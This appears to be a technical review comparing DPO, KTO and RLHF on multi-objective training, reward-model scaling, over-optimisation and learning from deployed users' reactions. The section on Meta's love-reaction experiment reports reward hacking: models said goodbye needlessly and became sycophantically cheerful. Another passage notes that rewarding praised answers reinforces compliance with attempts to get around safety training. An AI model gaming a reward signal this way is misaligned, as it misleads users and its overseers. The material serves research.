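Balancing several objectives doesn't require reinforcement learning. In theory, MODPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF for any weighted sum that gives the labelled objective some weight, and its coin-flip version extends this to any rule that scores finished responses. Doing without separate reward models is harder. Methods that use only labelled pairs can also balance objectives, but a label doesn't record how much better one response is than the other, so there is less information about how to trade one objective against another.

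These experiments don't establish which approach produces better policies. None of them included a well-tuned reinforcement learning baseline on a combined reward, and most of the reported gains are over other variants of DPO. Most of the methods used offline training, so they are open to the same distribution shift as ordinary DPO. Vu and colleagues' experiments show that a multi-objective DPO loss can be used with fresh samples instead. A fair test would compare that kind of training with GRPO, using the same reward models, prompts and weights. Until someone runs one, the need to balance objectives is a reason to collect separate labels or train separate reward models, but not in itself a reason to choose PPO or GRPO.

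## What large preference datasets add

People often cite a large preference dataset as a reason to use RLHF, although most of the theory covered so far predicts that DPO catches up as the number of pairs grows. The argument depends on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that reward models keep improving as developers add pairs, that they gain more from those pairs than a DPO-trained policy does, and that reinforcement learning turns a better reward model into a better policy.

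### Fifteen million votes

Paid annotators can't label tens of millions of pairs, so *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Each pair consists of two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net upvotes counts as preferred. The paper trains reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs, then measures their Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

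The effect of more data depended on the kind of test. Some tests contained deliberate flaws, such as a false statement inserted into a good answer, or a well-written answer to a different question. On these tests, the loss followed a power law at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the data reduced it by roughly the same percentage.

Improving on tests with a correct answer, such as maths, coding and science questions, also required a large model. The 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest model didn't improve on any.

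Tests of subjective preference showed no such trend. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. On all three, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, regardless of model size.

Part of the reason is length. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter. More data slowly raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the model relied less on length. But Chatbot Arena voters and GPT-4 tend to like long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that stops favouring such answers scores lower on those tests. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter model on two of the three tests, but more training data still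 didn't help. StackExchange voters may want different things from other people, in which case more of their votes won't teach a model what Chatbot Arena visitors like.

The choice of forum also mattered. In an earlier test with 800,000 pairs from each source, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4% on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0% after Reddit and 69.0% after Quora. Training only on StackExchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%, so judgements about maths answers carried over well to other subjects.

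Training on the forum votes was also useful as a first stage before training on ordinary preference data. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter reward model without and with that first stage, after correction for style.

| Preference data used afterwards | Maths | Coding | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.9 / 77.2 | 60.8 / 69.3 | 64.8 / 66.7 |
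| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.8 / 78.2 | 67.3 / 70.2 | 65.1 / 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 79.4 / 83.0 | 72.2 / 73.5 | 68.1 / 68.9 |

The first stage helped most when the later dataset was small. Although the three datasets also differ in quality, this is what one would expect if extra pairs have diminishing returns.

### Forty million pairs, many of them mislabelled

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, most of them labelled by language models. They found that quantity alone helped little. In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set didn't improve the reward model. A model trained on a combination of the popular open datasets averaged 68.9% on seven reward model benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for a model trained on the best single dataset.

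The team therefore built a process for checking labels. Annotators first verified a small set of pairs, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled other pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. After each round, the team found the human-checked pairs that the latest reward model got wrong, and sent similar pairs for labelling. Eight rounds covered about a million pairs. The team checked the rest automatically. A pair passed only if a reward model trained only on human-checked labels agreed with the original label, and either a second reward model or the language models agreed too.

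The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on the starting set and on the data accumulated after eight rounds.

| Treatment of the labels | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by a reward model and language models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with labels judged wrong reversed instead of discarded | 73.0 | 83.0 |

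Reversing labels helped because so many of the original labels were wrong. People reviewed a sample of the pairs whose labels the automatic check had reversed, and agreed with the reversal 92% of the time.

More data helped when the labels were clean. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 85.8%. An experimental version that also used reversed pairs from the 14 million rejects reached 88.6%. The later pairs improved the model much less per pair than the first few hundred thousand.

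Unlike WorldPM, these models also improved on matters of taste. The 8-billion-parameter model's choices matched those of Chatbot Arena voters 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. This may be due to careful labelling or to exposure to similar votes, because the public datasets Liu and colleagues examined include votes from the same website. A reward model trained only on 100,000 of those votes scored 69.4% on this test, the best result for any single open dataset. Matters of taste were also the hardest to label. Language models alone matched the human-checked labels on 75% of pairs with a fairly objective answer but only 63% of subjective ones. The full process raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

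So reward models improve with millions of pairs if the labels are reliable. Neither project compared this improvement with what DPO would gain from the same pairs.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an ordinary reward model by training both on the same pairs, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three datasets, then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

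On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were almost equally accurate, averaging 76.6% for the ordinary reward models and 76.7% for the implicit rewards. On the other datasets, the averages were 66.3% and 63.5%. The ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90% of these comparisons, by at most about 7 percentage points. The implicit reward sometimes did better when the training and test datasets were similar. For example, after training on Chatbot Arena conversations, the smallest model's implicit reward was about one percentage point more accurate on two other chat datasets.

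Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each score depends on the words in a response. An ordinary reward model multiplies the network's final internal state, h, by a vector u:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

If the internal states stay fixed, a training step moves u in the direction h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l). Every response whose state resembles the preferred response's state then scores higher, even if the two responses share no words. Internal states tend to reflect meaning, so paraphrases of the preferred response also score higher.

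The implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model answers "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope" with a probability of 25% each, and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If training raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1, their probabilities become 53% and 7%, while "Sure" and "Nope" both fall to 20%. The implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" remain equal, so the model has learned nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that this holds for any one-token responses missing from the training data, as long as the model's internal states stay fixed.

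With longer responses, direct preference optimisation can move the rewards of paraphrases in the wrong direction. Raising the probability of "agree" after "Of course I" lowers the probability of every other word in that position, including "concur", so a paraphrase of the good answer loses reward. Lowering the probability of "disagree" after "No, I" raises the probability of the alternatives, including "object", so a paraphrase of the bad answer gains reward.

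To test this, the team trained models of about a billion parameters to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Ordinary and implicit reward models were both 100% accurate on the original wordings. When the team paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models remained 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

That test used eight answers, so the wording was unusually easy to memorise. The next table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on realistic data.

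| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH (maths) | A different set of maths pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
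| RewardMATH (maths) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

This may explain why ordinary reward models do better than implicit ones even on data like their training data, a question Swamy and colleagues left open. Held-out chat responses express familiar kinds of content in new words, so for an implicit reward they are partly unlike the training data. But Lin and colleagues found no such advantage on average, so it may also depend on the models and training settings.

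The two teams' results also conflict on unfamiliar subjects. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards trained on chat data were 10 points better than ordinary reward models on maths and code. When Lin and colleagues trained their smallest model on UltraFeedback, its ordinary reward model scored 83% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and its implicit reward scored 72%. The evidence that ordinary reward models do better is therefore stronger for new wordings than for new subjects in general.

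Razin and colleagues also challenge the idea that an implicit reward is less accurate because the policy has to learn to write good answers as well as judge them. They prove that a policy's implicit reward can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ while the probability of a right answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a right answer with an original probability of one in 10²⁰ would still almost never be generated. In an experiment, models learned to recognise a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, even though the policy never produced a correct route.

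This doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why RLHF produces better policies, as Razin and colleagues note. If writing good answers is harder to learn than judging them, one would expect a policy that can recognise good answers but can't write them.

### More data doesn't clearly favour the reward model

These experiments show that reward models are often more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards after training on the same pairs. Neither team varied the size of the dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap grows with the number of pairs. Of the teams that did vary it, Shi and colleagues found that the reward model's lead was largest when data were scarce, and Swamy and colleagues found no trend.

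The explanation based on wording also gives some reason to expect DPO to benefit more from a large dataset. If the implicit reward does badly on phrases missing from its training data, more varied pairs should help by leaving fewer such phrases. Swamy and colleagues tested whether reward models make better use of varied data and found little support for that idea either. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of model on millions of carefully checked pairs, so the gap may be different at that scale.

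### Scoring new prompts and training new policies

A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs doesn't measure how useful it is for other tasks, such as scoring responses to prompts for which nobody has collected preferences. Lin and colleagues tested this use with iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on UltraFeedback, then had it respond to new prompts. They picked the best and worst responses using either an ordinary reward model or the implicit reward of the first DPO model.

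| Judge of the new responses | After ordinary DPO | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

The figures are length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The implicit reward could also score new prompts, but using it gave only about a quarter of the improvement. All the training used the DPO loss, so the gain came from a separate reward model and fresh responses, not from PPO or GRPO.

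Developers can also use one reward model to train many policies. Lin and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter reward model took 36 GPU-hours to train on about 100,000 pairs. At that rate, one pass over the 26 million pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would take around 9,400 GPU-hours. A reward model needs this training only once, while offline DPO on all those pairs would take a similar amount of GPU time for every new policy. With the reward model trained, each policy can learn from a much smaller set of prompts, as in Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, which used about 7,500.

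This is probably the best argument for RLHF when a dataset is very large, but it has limits. A developer could run DPO on a few hundred thousand well-chosen pairs instead of all 26 million. Online DPO can reuse a reward model as well as PPO can. Generating responses also takes a lot of compute, so reinforcement learning may use up some of the compute that the smaller set of prompts saves.

### Whether a better reward model gives a better policy

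Liu and colleagues tested their Skywork reward models by using them to train two policies with reinforcement learning. The table compares the reward models' average accuracy on the seven benchmarks with the policies' average scores on four tests of chat ability.

| Reward model | Reward model accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
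| Earlier Skywork, 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models gave better policies in both families, and the weakest reward model made the Llama policy worse. This is more encouraging than the 2024 result from Ivison and colleagues, who found that a large improvement in the reward model barely changed the policy. However, the team took the training prompts from its own pool of preference data, so the new reward models may already have been trained on pairs for many of those prompts. The team also didn't compare the policies with one trained by DPO.

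Wang and colleagues report smaller gains. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, after first training one of them on the StackExchange votes. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The policy whose reward model had trained on the votes scored 8 points higher than the other on an internal coding test and 5 points higher on both creative writing and instruction following. On public benchmarks, it scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard and almost the same on AlpacaEval, where both policies were already near 91%.

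Earlier and more systematic tests were less favourable. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 20 models trained using policies and reward models of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters. A 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of reasoning and knowledge before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. On a Chinese-language test of general chat, the smaller reward model gave better results. The team suggests that the larger one had fitted noise in the preference labels.

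Reinforcement learning also gained much less from the reward model than *best-of-n sampling* did, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The comparison favours best-of-n, because it needs n responses every time someone uses the model, while the trained policy needs only one. But it shows that the reward model could identify better answers than the policy learned to produce.

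With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, larger policies improved less. The average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. A large policy has less room to improve, and the reward model's feedback may add little to what it has already learned.

More prompts for reinforcement learning didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues had over 200,000 prompts, but scores on maths and coding improved early in training and then levelled off, even as the reward kept rising. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected prompts used in training from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, apparently because good prompts were scarce.

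Hou and colleagues recommend a moderate number of high-quality prompts for training the policy with reinforcement learning, but as much varied data as possible for training the reward model. When they varied the reward model's training data, using 11,000 maths questions with up to 40 solutions each, adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions. They measured this only with best-of-n sampling, and the labels recorded whether each solution was correct, not which one people preferred. So the experiment doesn't show how much a larger preference dataset improves the policy.

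### Over-optimisation and the size of the dataset

The rising reward and flat test scores in Hou and colleagues' experiments fit a known problem. A reward model's errors matter more as the policy optimises harder against it, because the policy finds responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by this "gold" model, then optimised policies against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

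Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. For best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning respectively, the gold score closely followed

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method (b is unrelated to the KL coefficient β). The constant a describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and b how strongly further optimisation counts against it. The team fitted the first formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

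For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks when log d = a/b − 1, where its value is b·d. If a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55, with a gold score of 0.74. By a KL divergence of 200 the gold score has fallen to 0.50, and by about 400 all the improvement is gone, while the proxy score may still be rising. If a better reward model lowers b by 10%, to 0.09, the peak moves to a KL divergence of about 106 and the gold score there rises by about a quarter, to 0.93.

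Larger reward models had roughly this effect. For reinforcement learning, the team could use the same value of a for all sizes, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and only b had to change. More preference pairs also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, though the constants varied less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size were little better than chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many pairs helped a lot, whereas training four times on the same pairs was no better than training once.

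Random error explains part of the loss. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores also favours responses whose noise happens to be positive. When the noise has a third of the variance of the true score, only about 75% of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the true score, and better data would increase that share. But with well-behaved noise, the true score would keep rising, though more slowly. The fall in the gold score means that the reward model must also make larger errors on the unusual responses that strong optimisation produces.

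A KL penalty didn't fix over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It stopped the policy from drifting as far, but the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same as without it, so the effect was like ending training early. They warn that this result could depend on their settings. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, which Hou and colleagues also found later, but they didn't over-optimise any sooner.

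DPO has no separate reward model whose mistakes it could exploit in this way, but its results follow almost the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. SLiC is a related method whose loss stops widening the gap between two responses once the preferred one is far enough ahead. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

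The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and the largest was the most resistant. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the decline, so longer summaries alone didn't explain it.

Rafailov and colleagues say the problem arises because preference pairs only loosely constrain the policy, as in the earlier example of a response missing from the data.

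Their most worrying finding for someone with a large dataset is how early the decline began. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies generally performed best after a quarter of the first pass over the data. The remaining pairs in that pass were new to the policy, so memorising repeated examples doesn't explain the decline. Training on more pairs from the same source, under the same settings, made the policy worse.

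They also found almost no relationship between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the quality of the policy's summaries. Accuracy gaps like those Lin and colleagues and Razin and colleagues measured may therefore be a poor guide to which method produces better responses. The main experiments used a dataset of fixed size, so they don't show whether a larger and cleaner one would delay the decline under DPO, as more data did for the reinforcement learning policies in Gao and colleagues' tests.

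## Training on the reactions of deployed users

Users react to a chatbot's answers in many ways, such as pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, adding an emoji, complaining, or rephrasing their question. These reactions cost a developer very little to collect, and they come from the model's actual users instead of paid annotators. But they rarely form preference pairs, because a chatbot normally gives one answer to each prompt and most users don't react to it.

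### Why the DPO loss needs pairs

In the DPO loss, the term β log Z(x) cancels only between two responses to the same prompt. With a thumbs-up for a single response, the term remains because there is no second response to subtract. Pairing a liked response to one prompt with a disliked response to another doesn't cancel it either, because Z(x) differs between prompts.

Reactions are also rare. Meta's chatbot lets users add a heart emoji, or "love" reaction, to a message, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 0.1% of the model's messages receive one. If the chatbot answered every prompt twice, about one pair in 500 would contain exactly one loved answer. A user who doesn't react may be satisfied or may have given up. Written feedback is more common but mostly negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language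 model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model labelled 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neither.

Other signals arrive late. A developer may care most about whether people come back the following week, but it's hard to trace a return visit to one answer among dozens. Han and colleagues looked for an immediate signal that correlates with later use. Among new users, a 10-point increase in the share of first-day messages with a love reaction was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot may both react more and return more.

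A developer can get real pairs by showing users two answers and asking them to choose, as Chatbot Arena does. But asking for feedback can be disruptive (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*), so most deployed systems collect far more single reactions than comparisons.

### KTO: a direct method for single responses

Direct training doesn't have to use pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss that needs only a response and a label of desirable or undesirable. With s = +1 for a desirable response and −1 for an undesirable one, the loss is

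$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y\left(1 - \sigma\left(s\,\beta\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} - z_0\right)\right)\right)\right]$$

where z₀ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and λ_y sets how much desirable and undesirable examples count. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. In the prospect theory of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, which here is z₀.

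The reference point replaces the second response in DPO. For an optimal RLHF policy, βz₀ is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses to the prompt. That average and the labelled response's implicit reward both contain −β log Z(x), so subtracting the average cancels this term and leaves the response's true reward minus the average true reward of the policy's responses. In the earlier two-response example, A and B had implicit rewards of 0.28 and −0.72, and the average over the policy's responses was 0.16. Subtracting 0.16 gives 0.12 for A and −0.88 for B, the same values as subtracting the policy's average true reward of 0.88 from their true rewards of 1 and 0.

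In practice the cancellation is only approximate, because measuring z₀ properly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and uses that average as z₀ for the whole batch (or zero, if the average is negative).

KTO also gives surprising labels less weight, whereas DPO gives them more. Suppose a user liked an answer that the policy currently scores as very bad, with a value of −5 inside the σ. An example's weight in the KTO update is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which falls from 0.25 at the start of training to less than 0.01 for this example. In DPO, the weight of a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin rises from 0.5 to 0.99. KTO is therefore safer when the surprising label is a mistake, but when the label is correct, the policy learns little from an example that could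 have corrected a large error. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO may underfit for this reason.

The weights λ_y help with lopsided feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. At WildChat's ratio of 17 negative messages to 1 positive, each positive example would need 17 to 25 times the weight of a negative one. To test KTO on imbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after discarding up to 90% of the desirable responses. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

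In another test, they kept only one response per prompt from a public dataset, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs. Each figure has an uncertainty of nearly 4 points, so the result suggests that KTO can match DPO without pairs, but not that it is better.

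The team also tried a version of PPO on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each preferred response and −1 for each rejected one. It matched DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. So a direct method can learn from yes-or-no labels unless it uses a pairwise loss. But all these labels came from datasets in which people had compared answers, not from the clicks of deployed users.

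### Meta's experiment with love reactions

RLHF can use single responses too, because the reward model can be an ordinary classifier that predicts a user's reaction. This loses some accuracy. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs, discarded one response from each, and trained a reward model to classify the remaining responses as accepted or rejected. When choosing between two answers to the same prompt, it was only about 3% less accurate than a model trained on the full pairs.

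For their main system, they trained a Llama 3 8B classifier on a million examples from Meta's chatbot. Love reactions made up 10% of these examples but only 0.1% of messages, so the 100,000 love reactions represent about 100 million messages. On later conversations, the classifier gave a randomly chosen loved response a higher score than an unloved one 85% of the time.

The classifier was better at predicting how whole models would do. Han and colleagues used it to score the answers of ten earlier models to the same 10,000 prompts. Each model's average score was compared with the change in love reactions when Meta tested that model on users, and the correlation was 0.95. None of the ten had been trained directly for love reactions, so the correlation doesn't show whether the classifier stays accurate once a policy is optimised for the classifier's score.

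They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using separate reward models for love reactions, helpfulness and safety. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on love reactions was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
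|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in users' love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in love reactions is convincing for the aggressive version but less certain for the moderate one. A million prompts at the baseline rate produce only about 1,000 love reactions, so the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase is wide, from roughly 1% to 19%. This interval assumes that prompts are independent. Meta assigned users rather than prompts to the three versions, and one user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

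Han and colleagues report a drop in helpfulness of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages don't mean much, because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The aggressive version scores 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable loss but a smaller one than "16%" suggests.

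### What the model learned to do

Users often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, and sometimes did so in every turn when a user's messages were unclear. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in this version. But the moderate version said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

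The models' tone also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a love reaction. Filtering such examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

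They suggest it would be better to reward love reactions only when the helpfulness score is already high, much like the gated rewards for correct and brief answers described earlier. They didn't test this.

Despite the paper's title, the team used the fine-tuning version of Meta's CGPO rather than PPO or GRPO. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a separate reward model and fresh samples can use rare clicks to change a model's behaviour measurably. It had no DPO or KTO arm, so it doesn't show that a direct method would have done worse. With the same classifier, the team could have paired the best and worst of the four responses and trained with online DPO.

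### Feedback in users' replies

A written reply can carry more information than an emoji, because a user may explain what was wrong. But someone has to find the feedback first. Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn in 108 conversations, then tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify the turns that contained feedback. It found only 36% of them, and about 39% of the turns it flagged weren't feedback. Many labels produced this way may therefore be wrong, even if every user reacts sensibly.

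Users sometimes praise bad answers. In Chatbot Arena conversations, Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts followed by praise were attempts to get around a model's safety training, and the users were praising the model for complying. Prompts that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. A developer who rewards all praised answers will therefore reward the model for complying with some of these attempts.

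Two 7-billion-parameter models were trained with KTO on positive and negative feedback from real conversations. MT-Bench and WildBench are tests in which a language model grades answers, and WildBench's questions are longer and harder.

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
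| KTO, Chatbot Arena feedback | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| KTO, WildChat feedback | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |

KTO helped Mistral, which started from a low level, but it had no effect on Vicuna's results on the easy test and worsened them on the hard one. The team also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers users had complained about, and trained on the rewrites. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved results on MT-Bench in three of four cases but worsened them on WildBench in all four, possibly because WildBench prompts already state what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

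Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they asked models to revise 1,000 real answers that users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. A judge model decided whether each revision had fixed the problem. Seeing the criticism raised the success rate from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

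They then took the cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a judge to compare the two revisions without seeing the feedback. The judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. Ties counted as failures. If judges often miss the improvements that users ask for, tests such as WildBench may underestimate the value of user feedback. Online DPO with a language model as the judge would miss the same improvements, and user reactions might help to correct this.

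The evidence is weaker for real conversations than for artificial ones. When the team inserted errors into good answers, human checkers agreed closely with the judge about which revisions had fixed them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real conversations the kappa was only 0.24. The test also favoured revisions written with the feedback, because a revision counted as a fix if it addressed that feedback. It measured a single revision, not what a model retains after training.

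Some feedback applies only to the person who gave it. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan has a fair point, but the model shouldn't give everyone vegan recipes. A language model judged that 47.9% of the real feedback should apply to all users asking the same question. Training a single policy on the rest would teach it to apply individual users' preferences to everyone, whether the developer used DPO, KTO or RLHF.

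### Building pairs from complaints

When a user complains about an answer, a developer can use that answer as the rejected response in a preference pair and have a language model write the preferred one. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with 148,715 WildChat conversations, about 13% of which contained feedback. GPT-4 identified the dissatisfied users, summarised what they wanted and wrote the preferred responses from those summaries. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both responses, using the summary only for the preferred one.

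The GPT-4 version produced 20,281 pairs. The team trained three small open models on each version, first with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses and then with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback prompts with new responses, which were also written by GPT-4 or the model itself. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | User feedback, GPT-4 responses | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 responses | User feedback, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
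|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 29.0 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 40.6 | 42.6 | 38.3 |

Training on user feedback usually did better than training on UltraFeedback, but by only 1 to 4 points, and it did slightly worse in one case. Most of the improvement would therefore have been available without user reactions. Part of the small advantage could come from the prompts, since WildChat's were long conversations and UltraFeedback's weren't.

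DPO can use deployment data once a developer has rebuilt it into preference pairs, but the results depend on the quality of the rewritten responses. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) built pairs from simulated users' feedback on two models' own answers. DPO lowered the average score on held-out tasks from 49.2 to 47.8 for one model and from 49.8 to 48.4 for the other. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses also left both models slightly below their starting scores, so the rewritten responses may have contributed more to the drop than the DPO loss did.

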